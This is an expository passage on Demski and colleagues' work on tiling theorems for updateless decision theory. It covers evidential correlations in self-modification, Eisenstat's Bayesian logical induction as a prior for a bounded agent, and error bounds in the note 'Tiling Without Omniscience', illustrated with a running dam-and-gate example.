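Under fine-grained fairness, fixing a choice now is equivalent to making the same choice later. A reader of Demski's 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness argued that this can fail for an updateless agent that reasons evidentially, treating its actions as evidence about the rest of the world. The agent's decision to rewrite itself and its later decision are different computations, so they may be evidence about different things. The agent may then prefer a successor that ignores correlations that hold for the later decision but not for the decision to rewrite.

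Suppose four neighbouring dams run programs much like the present A, a fifth runs a program like A's faster successor, and each neighbour that shares its water is worth 3 to A. If A locks in sharing tonight, that is evidence that the four will share, which is worth 12. If A leaves the choice to its successor and the successor shares, that is evidence only that the fifth will share, which is worth 3. A therefore prefers to lock in sharing, even if its successor would have shared anyway.

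Demski replied that a tiling argument always depends on assumptions, so one should ask when a theory tiles instead of whether it does. He would rule out the counterexample by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. In his view, the environment should respond to an agent's policy and not to the "rituals of cognition" that produce it. The reader agreed that this would defeat the counterexample but considered it a big assumption. A person deciding how to program an AI system probably resembles other people, and perhaps other evolved species, while a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later probably resembles other superintelligences, so the two decisions may have different correlations.

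The reader seems right about that case, since an agent's choice is evidence about others only to the extent that they reason alike. Demski's position is compatible with this, because he regards such assumptions as sanity checks. If UDT fails to tile without them but still chooses its successor sensibly, he would count that as a success.

The other assumptions about self-modification are also restrictive. They allow a modification to change A's response to only one forecast, but a real rewrite of A's code would change its responses to a great many. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this limit considerably, though not completely. An agent that learns from experience cannot learn whether a permanent change was a good idea, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

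In their model, a rewiring also always works, and A always knows which actions are rewirings. But opening a gate might shake the control room and damage A's computer, which would be an unplanned self-modification. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes the separate class of self-modifying actions and has the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its computation. According to *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the idea of letting instances of a UDT agent communicate came from Garrabrant, after Demski gave a conference talk. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several formal drafts while working on the theorem with Claude 4. He considers the finished paper an incremental improvement on *Understanding Trust*.

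### A prior for an agent that is still thinking

None of these theorems shows where an agent with limited computing time would get the prior for UDT. A UDT agent needs a list of possible observations, each with a probability, before it can choose how to respond to them. A logical inductor, which seems the natural source of the prior, revises its prices in ways that don't follow Bayes' rule, so it isn't clear what it "observed" between one day and the next.

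Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues set out in an appendix, treats each day's complete list of prices as the observation, even though a sentence describing the list is too long for the inductor to have priced. Eisenstat calls the sentences that the market really prices on a given day small, and all others large. He can set the prices of large sentences however he likes without making the inductor exploitable, and he uses this freedom as follows:

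1. The new reasoner gives small sentences the same prices as the original inductor, apart from rounding. Rounding keeps the number of possible price lists finite each day, and it must become more precise quickly.
2. Given that a particular list will be the inductor's prices on some later day, the new reasoner adopts the prices on that list.
3. If it is given the lists for two later days, it adopts the later one.
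4. The probabilities it gives to tomorrow's possible lists must average out to today's prices:

> today's price of φ = the sum, over every possible list, of (probability of the list) × (price of φ on the list).

Suppose today's price of "gate 2 is better" is 0.6, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 0.9 or 0.3. The two lists must then have equal probability, because the expected price has to be 0.6. If tomorrow's price is 0.9, the new reasoner has learned which list is correct and updated on it by Bayes' rule. The original inductor must already obey the basic laws of probability every day, and its deductive process must eventually confirm what the lists were.

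These rules still allow some absurd beliefs. If a price of 0.6 tomorrow is also possible, the reasoner could be certain that the price will be 0.6 and that nothing will change. The average would be correct, but the reasoner would have given zero probability to every price change that actually happens. Its small beliefs would probably contradict this, since logical inductors learn that their prices do change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the rules leave out some important requirements. They also suggest a version without rounding, which replaces the sum with an integral over all possible price lists and measures how close each one is to the true list.

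UDT also has to estimate how good it would be to open gate 2 if it had a particular price list, and the sentences describing this are large as well. Sensible beliefs about small sentences, such as those about what gate 2 does, must therefore carry over to large ones. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two more conditions would help. The first, from Soto, is that confidence in a general claim should extend to its particular cases. The second is that estimates of quantities should be consistent with one another, so that the expected output of two turbines is the sum of the expected output of each. They hope some version of these conditions will yield a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with limited computation, but they have not proved one.

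### Letting the errors shrink

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 note on a personal website, asks what happens if faith in joint argmax is only approximately true. Suppose A may undervalue the result of its own rule by up to ε. The note's first theorem is that

> E(u | I take the self-modifying action m) ≤ the highest E(u | I take a) + ε.

This follows directly from the original proof, which uses the assumption once. The later steps are exact equalities, so the error does not grow. When A couldn't tell which gate its rule would pick, it undervalued the result by 2 and preferred the rewiring by the same amount, 8 − 6 = 2. A small error therefore creates only a small incentive to rewire, but any positive incentive is enough if the rewiring itself loses no utility. ε also has to bound the error for the worst pair of observations.

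The rest of the note is about removing the errors through learning. Its agent is a BRIA, which learns by testing hypotheses that promise rewards, and it takes its beliefs from a Bayesian logical inductor. According to the note, the average error per round shrinks to zero if the agent's beliefs about the relevant comparisons match how often those comparisons are true, and if it observes its rewards accurately enough. Further theorems extend this result to mistakes about action coordination and about the agent's own procedure.

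An average that shrinks to zero is a weak guarantee against self-modification. Suppose A is tempted to rewrite itself on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. That is 100 of the first 10,000 days, or 1 per cent, and the share keeps falling, but the temptations never stop. This hardly matters for choosing gates, but a rewrite can be permanent, so one such day may end the chain.

The main version of the argument also assumes that A's action on one observation gives it no evidence about its action on another. The note uses an example to show why this is needed. One action yields 0.9 if the agent's other choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while the alternative yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better either way. But if A expects to pair the first action with the bad choice and the alternative with the good one, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8, and so prefers the alternative. Newcomb's problem has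 the same structure, so the assumption excludes some of the cases that UDT was meant to handle. Demski's essay *What comes with cheap math?* warns that it is easy to "fudge things by adding assumptions", even when a computer has checked the proof.

The note gives two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can settle for a more limited kind of optimality, which it can check from its own prices, or it can be required to explore. Exploration would let A learn the value of each combination by trying it, without having to trust its own rule in advance. But A would have to keep taking actions that look worse to it, and exploration made the proof fail in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*.
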